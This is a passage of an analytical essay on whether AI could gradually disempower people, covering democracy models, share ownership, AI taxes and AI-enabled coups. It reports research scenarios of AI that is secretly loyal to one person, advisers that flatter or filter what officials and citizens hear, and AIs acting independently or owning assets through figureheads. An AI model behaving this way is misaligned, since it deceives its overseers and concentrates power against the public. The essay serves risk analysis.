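In the simplest version of the model, democracy survives even if the threat of revolt fades after people have the vote, because the elite has given up power for good. In the fuller version, the elite can stage a coup, and the threat of another revolt helps discourage it. Suppose democracy costs a rich person 10 per cent of income in tax each year, and a coup would cost a full year's income. With β = 0.95 again, and a one in ten chance each year that a revolt restores democracy, the coup saves tax worth about 69 per cent of a year's income, which is less than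 it costs. If nobody can ever revolt again, the coup saves tax worth two years' income, twice its cost. Voters might prevent the coup by agreeing to tax the rich less. They would then keep the vote but get less from it, which is close to what the slow AI scenarios describe.

The model leaves out a lot, including courts, parties and people who value democracy for its own sake. The historical evidence for it is mixed. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) found that European countries between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions elsewhere, which supports the model. But Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) found conflict over the distribution of wealth in only just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, and found that such conflict drove less than a third of the cases where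 democracy collapsed. The threat of revolution also doesn't explain well why women got the vote, as they did in New Zealand in 1893.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico explain the spread of the vote without relying on a threat of revolt. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), they argue that much of Britain's elite wanted a wider electorate because politicians would then have to compete by providing public goods, such as clean water in the growing cities, instead of handing out favours. If they are right, some powerful people have supported democracy for reasons that might outlast the fear of revolt.

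### Soldiers and the vote

Swedish suffrage campaigners used the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". Sweden introduced conscription in 1901 and extended the vote to nearly all men in 1909. Britain gave the vote to all adult men and most women over 30 in 1918, after four years of war. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam. In each case, people could point to a service the state needed from them.

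Technology created the need for mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, studies thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It concludes that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth.

Conscription did not reliably bring democracy, however. Tsarist Russia and the Soviet Union both had enormous conscript armies. Ending conscription has not so far taken the vote away, either. Britain stopped calling up young men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and both are still democracies. These cases come closest to a direct test of what happens when a democracy loses one of its reasons to need people. But both states still needed taxpayers, so the cases test the loss of only one kind of leverage.

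High taxes on the rich may have been less durable than the vote. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage argue that governments raised top tax rates sharply during the world wars because it seemed unfair to conscript the poor and spare the wealth of the rich. The fairness argument lost its force when countries gave up mass armies. The top US income tax rate fell from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988. Economic ideas and the ease of moving money abroad also changed in those years, so the end of the draft can be only part of the explanation.

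### Whether equality needs a disaster

Drago and Laine cite Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* (2017), a history of inequality that begins in the Stone Age. Scheidel attributes large reductions in inequality to mass warfare, violent revolution, state collapse or deadly epidemics. In Japan, one of his examples, the richest 1 per cent's share of all income fell from about a fifth in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945.

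The economist Daniel Waldenström disputes this for the modern West. In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), he argues that wealth became more equal in the twentieth century mainly because ordinary people bought homes and built up pensions, and less because wars destroyed fortunes. Inequality also fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without a war or a plague, though Scheidel considers that decline modest and possibly temporary. His claim is hard to refute because it covers only large reductions, and almost any peaceful one can seem too small to count.

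Scheidel's history is about wealth, which is not the same as accountability. The Russian and Chinese revolutions made incomes much more equal but left people with no means of removing their rulers. The Black Death also counts against the idea that rulers treat people well because they need them. It killed perhaps a third of Europe's population, which made workers scarce. Wages rose in England, but in much of eastern Europe landowners eventually tied peasants to the land. Both groups of landowners needed workers, but English landowners found it harder to stop them leaving. Slave owners also needed workers, who could not refuse. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work, which depends on law, organisation and having somewhere else to go.

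### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil states still need workers and soldiers, who can turn against the government. Iran's Shah had oil money and a large, well-equipped army. In late 1978 a strike by oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. If AI could have run the oil fields and staffed the army, the Shah would not have needed either group. Because oil states have needed both, their history doesn't show how a government behaves when neither workers nor soldiers can refuse it.

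Some Gulf states have partly ended their dependence on their citizens' labor by importing workers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work, cannot vote and may have to leave if they lose their jobs. The citizens are few enough for the government to keep them comfortable. This arrangement may be a better guide than Norway to a future with obedient AI. But these governments had never answered to voters, so their example cannot show whether an established democracy would come to treat its people this way.

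Oil states also depend on economies that need people. They sell fuel to countries full of drivers and factory workers, and buy food, machines and weapons from them. A government that lived off AI might depend on customers in the same way, and its income would fall if those customers had lost their wages to AI. That would limit how far it could neglect people. If AI-run firms mostly traded with one another, the limit would disappear, and people who wanted to leave would find no country where anyone still needed their work.

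## Whether obedient AI, votes and share ownership would keep people in control

People whose work nobody needs could still own shares, vote and ask an AI for advice. Many critics of gradual disempowerment accept that most people may lose their wages, and even that governments may then neglect them. But they doubt that everyone would lose control, because somebody would still own the companies and command the army, and would have strong reasons to keep doing so.

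### An adviser that tells the truth

The critics start by assuming obedient AI, which reliably does what its operator intends. Suppose a company's directors are about to vote on putting an AI system in charge, and they first ask their own AI what would happen to them. If it predicts that in ten years they will be unable to change the company's direction, they can choose another arrangement. A minister can ask the same about AI in her department. These people only have to want to keep their power, and don't have to be public-spirited or cooperate with anyone.

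This objection disputes the step from most people losing power to everyone losing it. Kulveit and colleagues explain why a state might neglect citizens it no longer needs, but presidents and the heads of AI companies are not in that position. They are also few in number and deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish anyone who breaks an agreement. If excellent advisers told them they were about to lose everything, they would probably find a way to stop. The critics therefore expect a slow loss of influence to end in concentrated power, unless AI turns out to be disobedient, in which case the danger is the more familiar one of AI taking over.

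People who defend the thesis answer by asking whom the AI obeys. A government's AI could serve the state, meaning its laws, procedures and interests, or it could serve particular people. The president may gradually be reduced to signing documents if it serves the state, while an AI that serves the president moves the country a long way towards personal dictatorship. Ordinary people face the more basic problem that they might not get an AI that represents them at all. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that building AI to act as part of a larger agent, rather than as an agent in its own right, would address this problem fairly directly. Another agreed, but wondered whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get such an AI even if it were easy to build.

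Having an obedient AI also doesn't make people wise. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. A prime minister may want to be in control in twenty years but also not want to hear that her favourite policy is failing, and an AI that doesn't tell her is still doing what she wants. Companies have a commercial reason to build such an AI, since users in the study by Sharma and colleagues tended to give better ratings to conversations that could weaken their judgement. Developers could instead build AI that favours the wishes people would endorse after careful thought, but then the developers would decide which of a person's wishes count, and that person would lose some control.

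Even good advice may not be enough if people have to act on it together. Two rival countries might both know that automating their military command puts them both at risk. To stop, each would have to trust the other's AI. One country's AI could inspect the code and training data of the other's, but the second country would worry that the inspecting AI was passing on secrets, and could not rule this out without inspecting that AI too. They would also have to agree on how to divide the gains from stopping. Some rulers might also choose a hundred years of wealth and power even if they knew their AI would do whatever it wanted afterwards.

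These are good reasons to expect mistakes and delay, but weaker reasons to expect every powerful person to make the same mistake. If only one owner in a hundred takes the advice, that owner still has assets and a say in what happens. So the critics are probably right that some humans would keep power if AI were obedient. That offers little reassurance to the other ninety-nine owners or to people who owned nothing in the first place.

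### What it costs to keep people in charge

In these scenarios, competition overcomes people's wish to stay in control. For example, two rival companies might both be run largely by AI. The people at the first tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, while the people at the second add the condition that they must remain in charge. If that condition slows the second company down, the first one wins, and its people are no longer in charge.

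The critics reply that the condition need not slow anyone down. The second company's AI can work as fast as its rival, without waiting for a human to approve each decision, as long as its owners can spend the profits and make the final decision about what the company is for. The remaining cost is keeping some humans alive, which would be small for a very rich company.

Making AI obedient could still take time. Suppose either company may be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, so each has an even chance of winning. The careful company then stops for a month to work on obedience, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It now stays ahead only if it started with a lead of more than a month, which happens one time in three. Its chance of winning with an obedient AI is therefore just one in six, although it only has to pause once.

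A recurring loss would do much more damage than a one-off loss. If careful companies shrank by 5 per cent relative to careless ones every year, their relative size would halve in under 14 years and fall to less than a tenth after 50. So a lot depends on whether developers can secure control once or must keep giving up growth to maintain it. The loss might be a one-off if obedient AI could check its own successors with little effort. But owners who want a meaningful final say have to understand what they are deciding, and that may get harder with each new system. Nobody has measured either effect over the long run.

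People might keep the technical ability to shut AI down but be unable to use it in practice. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. Shutting the systems down may do too much damage, a human veto may put whoever uses it at a disadvantage, or the law may lock in the AIs' position. People may also never become good enough at coordinating, or may hand over power voluntarily. Governments face the first problem with electricity. They can legally cut off the country's supply, but no minister treats this as an option because hospitals would stop working.

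GideonF defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing the ability to "meaningfully exert any influence" over the direction of civilisation. This definition is very demanding, because it would not apply if ten people kept a working veto while eight billion had no say. Much of the disagreement between the thesis and its critics comes from this kind of wording, since both sides can agree that most people would lose their influence and still disagree about whether a few would keep theirs.

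### Living off an index fund

An index fund buys a small piece of every company on a list, such as 500 of the largest American firms. Its investors can earn returns without working or guessing which company will do best. If AI makes companies far more productive, these investors get richer along with the economy, so share ownership is often proposed as a way for people to live without wages.

As an invented example, take a household with $100,000 in a fund that pays out 4 per cent a year. Over twenty years, the total value of all companies rises tenfold. The result depends on where the growth happens:

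| | Value of the holding | Yearly income | Share of all company wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100,000 | $4,000 | 100% |
| The fund holds every company | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | 100% |
| Only 40% of the growth is in companies the fund holds | $460,000 | $18,400 | 46% |
| The household owns no shares | $0 | $0 | None |

In the third row, the household is more than four times as wealthy, but its share of the economy has fallen by more than half. Its investment income has risen by $14,400, which would not replace most full-time wages, although the money might buy more if AI-made goods are cheap.

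The last row applies to many people. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) that 42 per cent of Americans held no stocks in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half, property, usually the family home, makes up about half of all wealth, and a cheap house doesn't earn its owner more when factories are automated.

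Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If AI did all the work and everyone's wealth were invested in the same mix of all companies and property, incomes would become as unequal as wealth is now, at about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Ownership of listed shares is more unequal than wealth overall, at well over 0.9.

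People also disagree about whether wealth would then become more unequal. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, sets out the argument that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return, so the distribution of wealth would stay roughly as it was before the transition. Trammell and Patel expect it to become steadily more unequal, because the rich save more of their income and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. One reason is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, and large investors can afford to investigate it.

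Small investors can buy into a private company when it lists its shares on a stock market, but much of its fastest growth may be over by then. They can get some of the earlier gains by owning shares in a listed company that invested sooner, as Microsoft did in OpenAI. A listing also does little to spread control. If a company sells only a tenth of its shares, the existing owners could still outvote small savers who bought all of that tenth. Trammell and Patel add that fewer companies may bother to list in a very unequal world, since companies list to raise money from the public and the public would have little.

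Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that no fund can fully cover an economy that is changing this fast. Like Duvenaud, he points to the landowning aristocracy, which lost its position because the growth was in canals, railways and factories, and many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little outside money.

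The arithmetic is simple. If a fraction *l* of wealth goes to newcomers in each round of growth, then after *n* rounds the original owners have a share of

(1 − *l*)ⁿ.

If newcomers get 1 per cent each round, the original owners are down to half after 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents probably keep less than half of the value in practice. If incumbents keep exactly half each round, the original owners have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The original owners can get richer in absolute terms the whole time, as the household in the table does.

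### Whether AI systems would own anything

The people who grew rich in the Industrial Revolution were still people, so humanity's share of wealth did not fall when a mill owner became richer than a duke. Beren's formula shows that today's owners could lose their share, but humans as a whole would lose theirs only if the wealth went to AI systems that keep what they earn.

Critics argue that competition rewards owners for telling an AI to make as much money as possible and never checking on it, but doesn't require them to give up the proceeds. Even if AIs received wages, copies would be so easy to make that the wages might fall to the price of the computing power they run on, leaving the AIs nothing to save. Defenders of the thesis answer that some companies earn more than their costs despite competition, reinvest the difference and build a lasting advantage.

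In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen the view that humans will own and control every AI, which Mowshowitz considers obviously false. He expects many people to set AI systems free on purpose, and others to let them act independently because it is more efficient. He also expects that if the law bans AIs from owning assets, some humans will agree to hold the assets for them. The ban would then have to cover these figureheads as well as the AIs. Laws against money laundering already try to catch figureheads, with mixed results.

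Beren is closer to the critics than his title suggests. He writes that there is "little direct economic incentive" to build independent agents when obedient ones are available. He expects independent agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or companies slowly allowing AIs more autonomy, and he thinks regulation could help a great deal with the last of these. So whether humans keep their share of the economy may depend mainly on whether states forbid AIs from owning property and can enforce the ban.

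Owning a company is also different from controlling it. Managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and someone with a little money in each of 500 firms has no reason to study any of them. If AI runs the firms, this gap in knowledge will be larger. Shareholders may still be paid even so. Most shareholders today have no idea what their companies are doing, yet they receive dividends because courts and company law protect them. But people who live off shares depend on that protection more than workers do, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage.

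Defenders of the thesis point out that Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. This shows that formal ownership can outlast control. But kings lost control through open conflict rather than gradual drift. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Later monarchs, aware of those examples, gave way more peacefully. The history therefore also fits the critics' view that removing powerful people requires a takeover or the threat of one.

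### Taxing AI, and who could repeal the tax

Since so many people own little or nothing, most of them would need the state to pass on some of the wealth. Taxes on work would not raise enough. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

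(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46 per cent of GDP when capital receives 40 per cent of income, and under 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing the use of AI instead. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and with a 10 per cent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government ten cents. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Smaller AI companies would also be exempt. The money would go to the country where the customer is, even if the model runs elsewhere. This matters for poorer countries, whose citizens have no vote in the United States or China and few shares in the companies there.

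The firms that run the data centres would check the bills in three steps:

1. They compare the AI company's token count with their own records.
2. If they can't verify the count, the company pays a standard rate based on average use of that type of model.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors examine how the model produced its output.

For now only the third option would work, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two. Companies will resist the third option to protect their trade secrets. A business that runs a freely available model on its own machines could avoid the tax altogether, unless governments tracked advanced chips.

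Taxing final consumption limits what the tax can do. Kulveit and colleagues worry about an economy that grows a hundredfold while people spend only three times as much as now. If people in that economy spent all their money on taxed AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise about 21 per cent of today's GDP, enough for a decent basic income, but only about 0.2 per cent of the larger economy's GDP. The tax could keep people comfortable without giving them much of a claim on the economy. Irwin, Wu and Barez confine their proposal to the period when humans are still the main consumers, and leave later taxes on AI-owned capital for more extreme forecasts.

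They also want governments to pass the tax early, before those governments lose their incentive to look after people. This is sensible, but a government that later loses that incentive may have no reason to keep the tax. The companies paying it would have much to gain from repeal. The recipients would want to keep it but, without work, could not strike to defend it.

Foreign governments could also apply pressure. The United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed the revenue of digital companies, most of which are American. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest that a coalition such as the European Union would be harder to bully, noting that the EU adopted its privacy rules and AI Act despite American opposition.

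A public wealth fund might last longer than a tax, because the state would own part of the AI economy instead of having to collect money from reluctant companies. Alaska's oil fund works in a similar way and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The next governor won office promising full payments, but the legislature continued to pay less than the old formula would have given. Most adult Alaskans could vote and many had jobs, but they still could not get the full dividend restored. They did keep a smaller dividend, which no politician has dared to abolish.

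A wealth fund has the same difficulty with unlisted companies as a household does. Norway's government decided in 2024 not to give its fund general permission to invest in them. A fund that owned large parts of the AI industry would create another problem, because whoever ran the state would also have strong influence over those companies.

Some critics of the thesis suggest giving the wealth to individuals. The state would tax AI, pay the money to every citizen, and require them to invest it and live off the returns. Eventually everyone would have an income that didn't depend on a new budget vote each year. It is a good idea, and it would probably be harder to undo than a dividend, because the government would have to take something people already owned. But a government can still do that, even when its citizens work and can vote. In 2008, during a financial crisis, Argentina's Congress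 moved the country's private pension accounts into the state system.

### What a vote could still do

The legislature can repeal any of these arrangements, and voters choose the legislature. Votes have a great advantage over shares because everyone has the same number of them. If most people were living badly while the AI economy boomed, a candidate could easily make the case for sharing the wealth. A large and determined majority in the United States could elect a Congress that taxed AI companies, banned AI from owning property, or closed data centres.

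People's control is already limited. In a liberal democracy, courts and property rights prevent a simple majority from ordering a particular company to switch off a particular computer, often for good reasons. Wealthy people and organised interests also have more influence than others. Comparing people's future control with an ideal democracy, rather than with what they have now, would exaggerate the loss.

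Mowshowitz draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same fact. He thinks ordinary people have little influence even today, and that this influence depends on what they could do if the government ignored them, such as refusing to work or rebelling. On this view, the vote is a peaceful substitute for other kinds of leverage and would lose its force if people lost that leverage. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, fear of another revolt helps deter a coup. Habit, law and a belief that losing candidates should leave office also protect election results, but no democracy has yet had to rely on these alone.

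Obedient AI could strengthen the vote or destroy it. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders, but they also sometimes obstruct a lawful government they dislike. AI officials that reliably followed the constitution would carry out an election result more faithfully than people do, but if they reliably followed the sitting president instead, they would carry out an order to ignore it. The outcome depends on whose orders the systems follow when a president and a court disagree. Officials and developers will have to settle that before the first disputed election, preferably while the public still has other ways of objecting.

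Voters might also give power away because AI-made media persuades them to. Critics think this danger is smaller than it sounds, because people have limited time for watching and reading. If human-friendly groups paid for 1 per cent of what AI produced, that could be enough to fill those hours with material just as engaging as the rest, and people could choose what suited them. Others reply that culture also shapes what suits people. Anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money already influence the political views of some very rich Americans, so money does not guarantee protection against bad ideas.

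The vote is still the most promising of the three protections for ordinary people. Good advice from an obedient AI is of limited use to people who can't act on it, and shares mainly help those who already own them. A working vote could correct both problems. But optimists who rely on taxes, public funds or a ban on AI ownership are then relying mainly on elections, and they have to explain why the people who control the AI would keep accepting the results.

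### Whether a comfortable life without power would be bad

People could lose control and still be well off. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that 1 per cent of American billionaires' wealth could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 if that wealth first doubled 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold. That would take eight years if the economy doubled every six months. Beren also expects people to live much better than now during the transition, while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

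Some people think it would be fine for people to lose control to AI. Retired people live off savings and pensions without contributing to production, and few of them think their lives are bad. Every individual is already powerless compared with the rest of society. Anyone's neighbours could rob them if they all decided to, but most people don't worry about this because the law protects them. Similar laws might protect humans if AIs were stronger. And if AI were wise and well-meaning, people might do better under its rule than under their own, which has often been selfish and incompetent.

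One weakness of the comparison with the law is that laws protect weak individuals partly because the people who enforce them also want protection, and because those who are strong today may be weak tomorrow. Chimpanzees are also weaker than human society, and they could never negotiate a law to keep people out of their forests. Humans would start from a better position because they would write the first laws and build the first AIs, but they would need those laws to last after they could no longer enforce them.

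Retired people can vote, and they have children and former colleagues who expect to retire one day. People with no power at all can only hope that those in charge never change their minds about supporting them. Even a small risk adds up over time. If there were a 5 per cent chance every decade that the payments stopped for good, the chance that they were still arriving after two hundred years would be only about 36 per cent. People who can remove a bad ruler are more likely to survive one, which is a reason to value power apart from pride.

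Another defence of relative disempowerment is that AI systems may matter morally too. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* imagines humans peacefully giving up their monopoly on control of the planet and sharing power with AIs, to the benefit of both. It borrows Beren's comparison with the aristocracy but treats it as encouraging. A LessWrong comment under *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that aristocrats could perhaps have delayed the Industrial Revolution for a few decades to protect their position, and that hardly anyone now wishes they had. It adds that parents accept that their children will one day run the world, and that a person who thinks AIs deserve a similar chance will find a gradual and peaceful loss of human power "much less troubling".

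This argument depends on AIs having interests of their own, and nobody knows whether they do. If AIs aren't conscious, nobody would enjoy a future that belonged to them, however much happened in it. The comparison with children is also generous, because children are usually raised by people who love them and grow up with human needs and feelings. AI systems get their goals from commercial training and, in the slow scenarios, from competition that rewards whatever spreads.

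The decline of the aristocrats is a better example, but it can support either side. It was good mainly because millions of other people gained income and, eventually, the vote. If AIs took over from humans and then had to compete until they could barely afford their own computing power, humans would lose power and the AIs would gain little. Someone who cares about both groups would want to know how the AIs would live and which of them would have a say.

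Kulveit and colleagues call a permanent loss of influence an existential catastrophe, which is too strong for people who care only about comfort. Their claim is easier to defend if it rests mainly on the loss being permanent, because people who can't take power back can't correct the decision to give it up if they were wrong about the AIs, the rulers, or what they would miss.

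## How a small group can gain lasting power without a sudden takeoff

Anyone who wants to ignore an election or a parliament has so far needed help from many other people. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and staff barricaded the doors. Within hours, 190 members had got inside and voted to lift martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it gave some credit for the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

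### Why rulers have needed other people

Dictators need help too, and their helpers are often the greatest danger to them. Armitage (2026), in *Regime Fragility in the United States*, notes that insiders brought down two-thirds of the dictators in political scientist Milan Svolik's data, which exclude those who died naturally or left by constitutional means. In democracies, officials can refuse an order they consider wrong. In 1973, President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon ended up worse off.

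The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is that all of them will go along. Suppose a plot needs twenty senior people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI does the work of fifteen of them, only five people could refuse, and the chance that all five go along is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

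Military officers deciding whether to back a coup watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, which is why researchers often treat a coup as a coordination problem. One early refusal can therefore lead to many others. But a thousand copies of the same AI system would probably all respond to an order in the same way, so the plotters would only have to get the training right once.

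*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove the need for people's willing cooperation. All three writers were at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A government or company replaces staff with AI that obeys whoever is in charge. In one of their examples, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first if they conflict.
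- **Secret loyalty.** Someone builds AI that appears to serve an institution but works for another person, as a spy does. Davidson and colleagues think a senior executive at an AI company is the most likely culprit, because that person could have AI do the work without any other human knowing.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people use far better AI than anyone else for strategy, hacking or weapons research. Companies already use new models internally for months before they release them, and they have good safety reasons to keep the most dangerous abilities to themselves.

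Davidson and colleagues expect a lot of pressure for government AI to follow the law. But the law is not always clear, and a head of government has the right to give orders. Crises also leave less time for scrutiny, and in a constitutional crisis an AI system may know only what its operators have told it about recent events.

Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so the case that one could happen rests on incentives and on what AI might be able to do. Such a coup requires AI that beats top human experts in the skills needed to seize power. AI systems' open and secret loyalties also matter much less if governments and armies don't use AI widely. The three researchers believe countermeasures could make the risk very low if people start work on them early.

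### Gaining power and keeping it

Even a successful coup is not enough for extreme power concentration. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, give a definition with three parts:

1. **Acquisition:** AI enables one actor or a small group to gain a great deal of economic, political or military power, or control over what people know.
2. **Disempowerment:** they use this power to severely disempower a majority of people.
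3. **Entrenchment:** the new order sustains itself, and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A company that sold nearly all the world's AI but still obeyed its regulators would meet only the acquisition condition. A president who ruled by decree for three years and then lost an election would have acquired power and disempowered people, but would not have become entrenched.

Entrenchment is the hardest part to establish because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Past rulers have lost power because they died, their allies turned on them, their people revolted or a foreign enemy defeated them. Stead and Hobbs suggest how AI could weaken each of these threats. Loyal AI could replace the generals and senior officials who might stage a coup, and automation could remove the leverage of workers and soldiers. AI could also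 keep pursuing a ruler's values after the ruler's death. A country with a large and growing lead in AI might have little to fear from its rivals.

The last of these is much harder than the others. A ruler who controlled only one country would still face other governments, which might have equally good AI and strong reasons to prevent a permanent dictatorship. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but add that states could make a permanent agreement not to interfere with one another.

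### What the 23 per cent estimate covers

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI is obedient. Someone who gives superintelligence a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century, and obedient AI a 60 per cent chance if it does, would get 0.23 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10 per cent.

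Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. This share is smaller mainly because a company would also have to overcome its own government, which could foresee the danger and has the means to stop it.

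These figures have wide ranges and rest on personal judgement, combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Breaking an estimate into parts can expose a contradiction, but it doesn't add evidence. The limit of 25 people also excludes some outcomes that would be just as bad for everyone else, such as permanent rule by a party elite of 5,000. Another LessWrong post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives more than 50 per cent to stable autocracy as the default result of current trends. Stable autocracy is a broader outcome than rule by 25 people, so the two estimates don't strictly conflict, but neither is precise enough to base a policy on.

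Presidents are plausibly more dangerous than chief executives, since they already have an army, a police force and the legal right to command them. However, a company may not need to defeat its government if the government cannot do without it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that countries will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually every army could depend on AI for its defence. A government in that position could still see that its AI supplier was too powerful, but it would find it much harder to do anything about it.

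### Which routes need a sudden lead

A sudden lead could come from AI that automates AI research. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after research is automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as three ordinary years. If that happened, the AI of a company four months ahead of its rivals would be as far ahead of theirs as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. Without such a jump, a lead of a few months makes little difference. Cotra observed in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all stayed within a few months of one another.

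The table below sorts the main routes by whether they depend on a jump of this kind.

| Route | Sudden technical lead? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | Helpful but not necessary | Years of faster investment, and rivals too weak to resist by the end |
| A democratic head of government teams up with an AI company | Not necessary | A willing company and weak checks on the government |
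| A leader stages a coup with automated forces | Not necessary | An army that relies on machines, and machines that put the leader above the law |
| Secretly loyal AI spreads through government | Helpful | Auditors with worse tools or too little access |
| A company leader acts alone | Usually necessary | A government that notices too late or depends on the company |
| One group outsmarts everyone else with vastly better AI | Necessary | Few rivals able to catch up |
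| Influence drifts to a small elite | Not necessary | Concentrated wealth and control over information |

Several of these routes, including the two that nonplus considers largest, could therefore unfold in a slow takeoff. The 23 per cent covers both fast and slow futures, so it isn't an estimate of the risk in a slow one alone. A slow pace makes it harder for a company to act alone, but does less to prevent an alliance between a company and a head of government, because the government already has most of the power such an alliance would need.

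### Drift without a plot

In the last route, nobody has to plan a takeover. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, imagined an America where people still vote, and the candidate who offers the nicest "material sops" wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy, chooses what gets investment and shapes what people believe.

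Her profile for 80,000 Hours describes a more detailed version. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 per cent of American AI computing power, but the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal is quietly dropped.

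By 2035 the executives' AI systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other council members hear. The executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about this get reassuring answers, usually from older versions of the same companies' models.

This scenario begins with very rapid progress, and Apex's systems secretly favour Apex, so it is not a pure case of slow drift. But a council that bought everything from one supplier could end up in a similar position without either condition, since the supplier would know far more than the council about how the systems reached their conclusions. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control could fail, describes officials who still sign off on policies while the machine infrastructure determines which policies are feasible.

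Hadshar argues that wealth, control over information and deliberate grabs for power would reinforce one another, though the experts she consulted disagree about which matters most. Power that concentrates only through drift is vulnerable because oligarchs compete. An oligarch who loses an argument about foreign policy can fund an opposition candidate, and that candidate can tell voters who has been making the decisions. For drift to last, the elite must either agree on most things or stop members who lose arguments from appealing to the public.

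### From a procurement contract to an election that changes nothing

An elected government could gain lasting power partly through drift and partly through deliberate steps. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* calls it "autocratisation" when leaders, elected or not, use advanced AI to entrench themselves. The example below is invented and set in a democracy where AI improves steadily and no company is far ahead.

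1. **Procurement.** The government buys AI for tax collection, benefits and policing, and later for military drones. One supplier wins most of the contracts because its systems work well together. A popular president insists that elected leaders should direct the civil service, so the AI follows presidential directives with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, and AI takes over their work.
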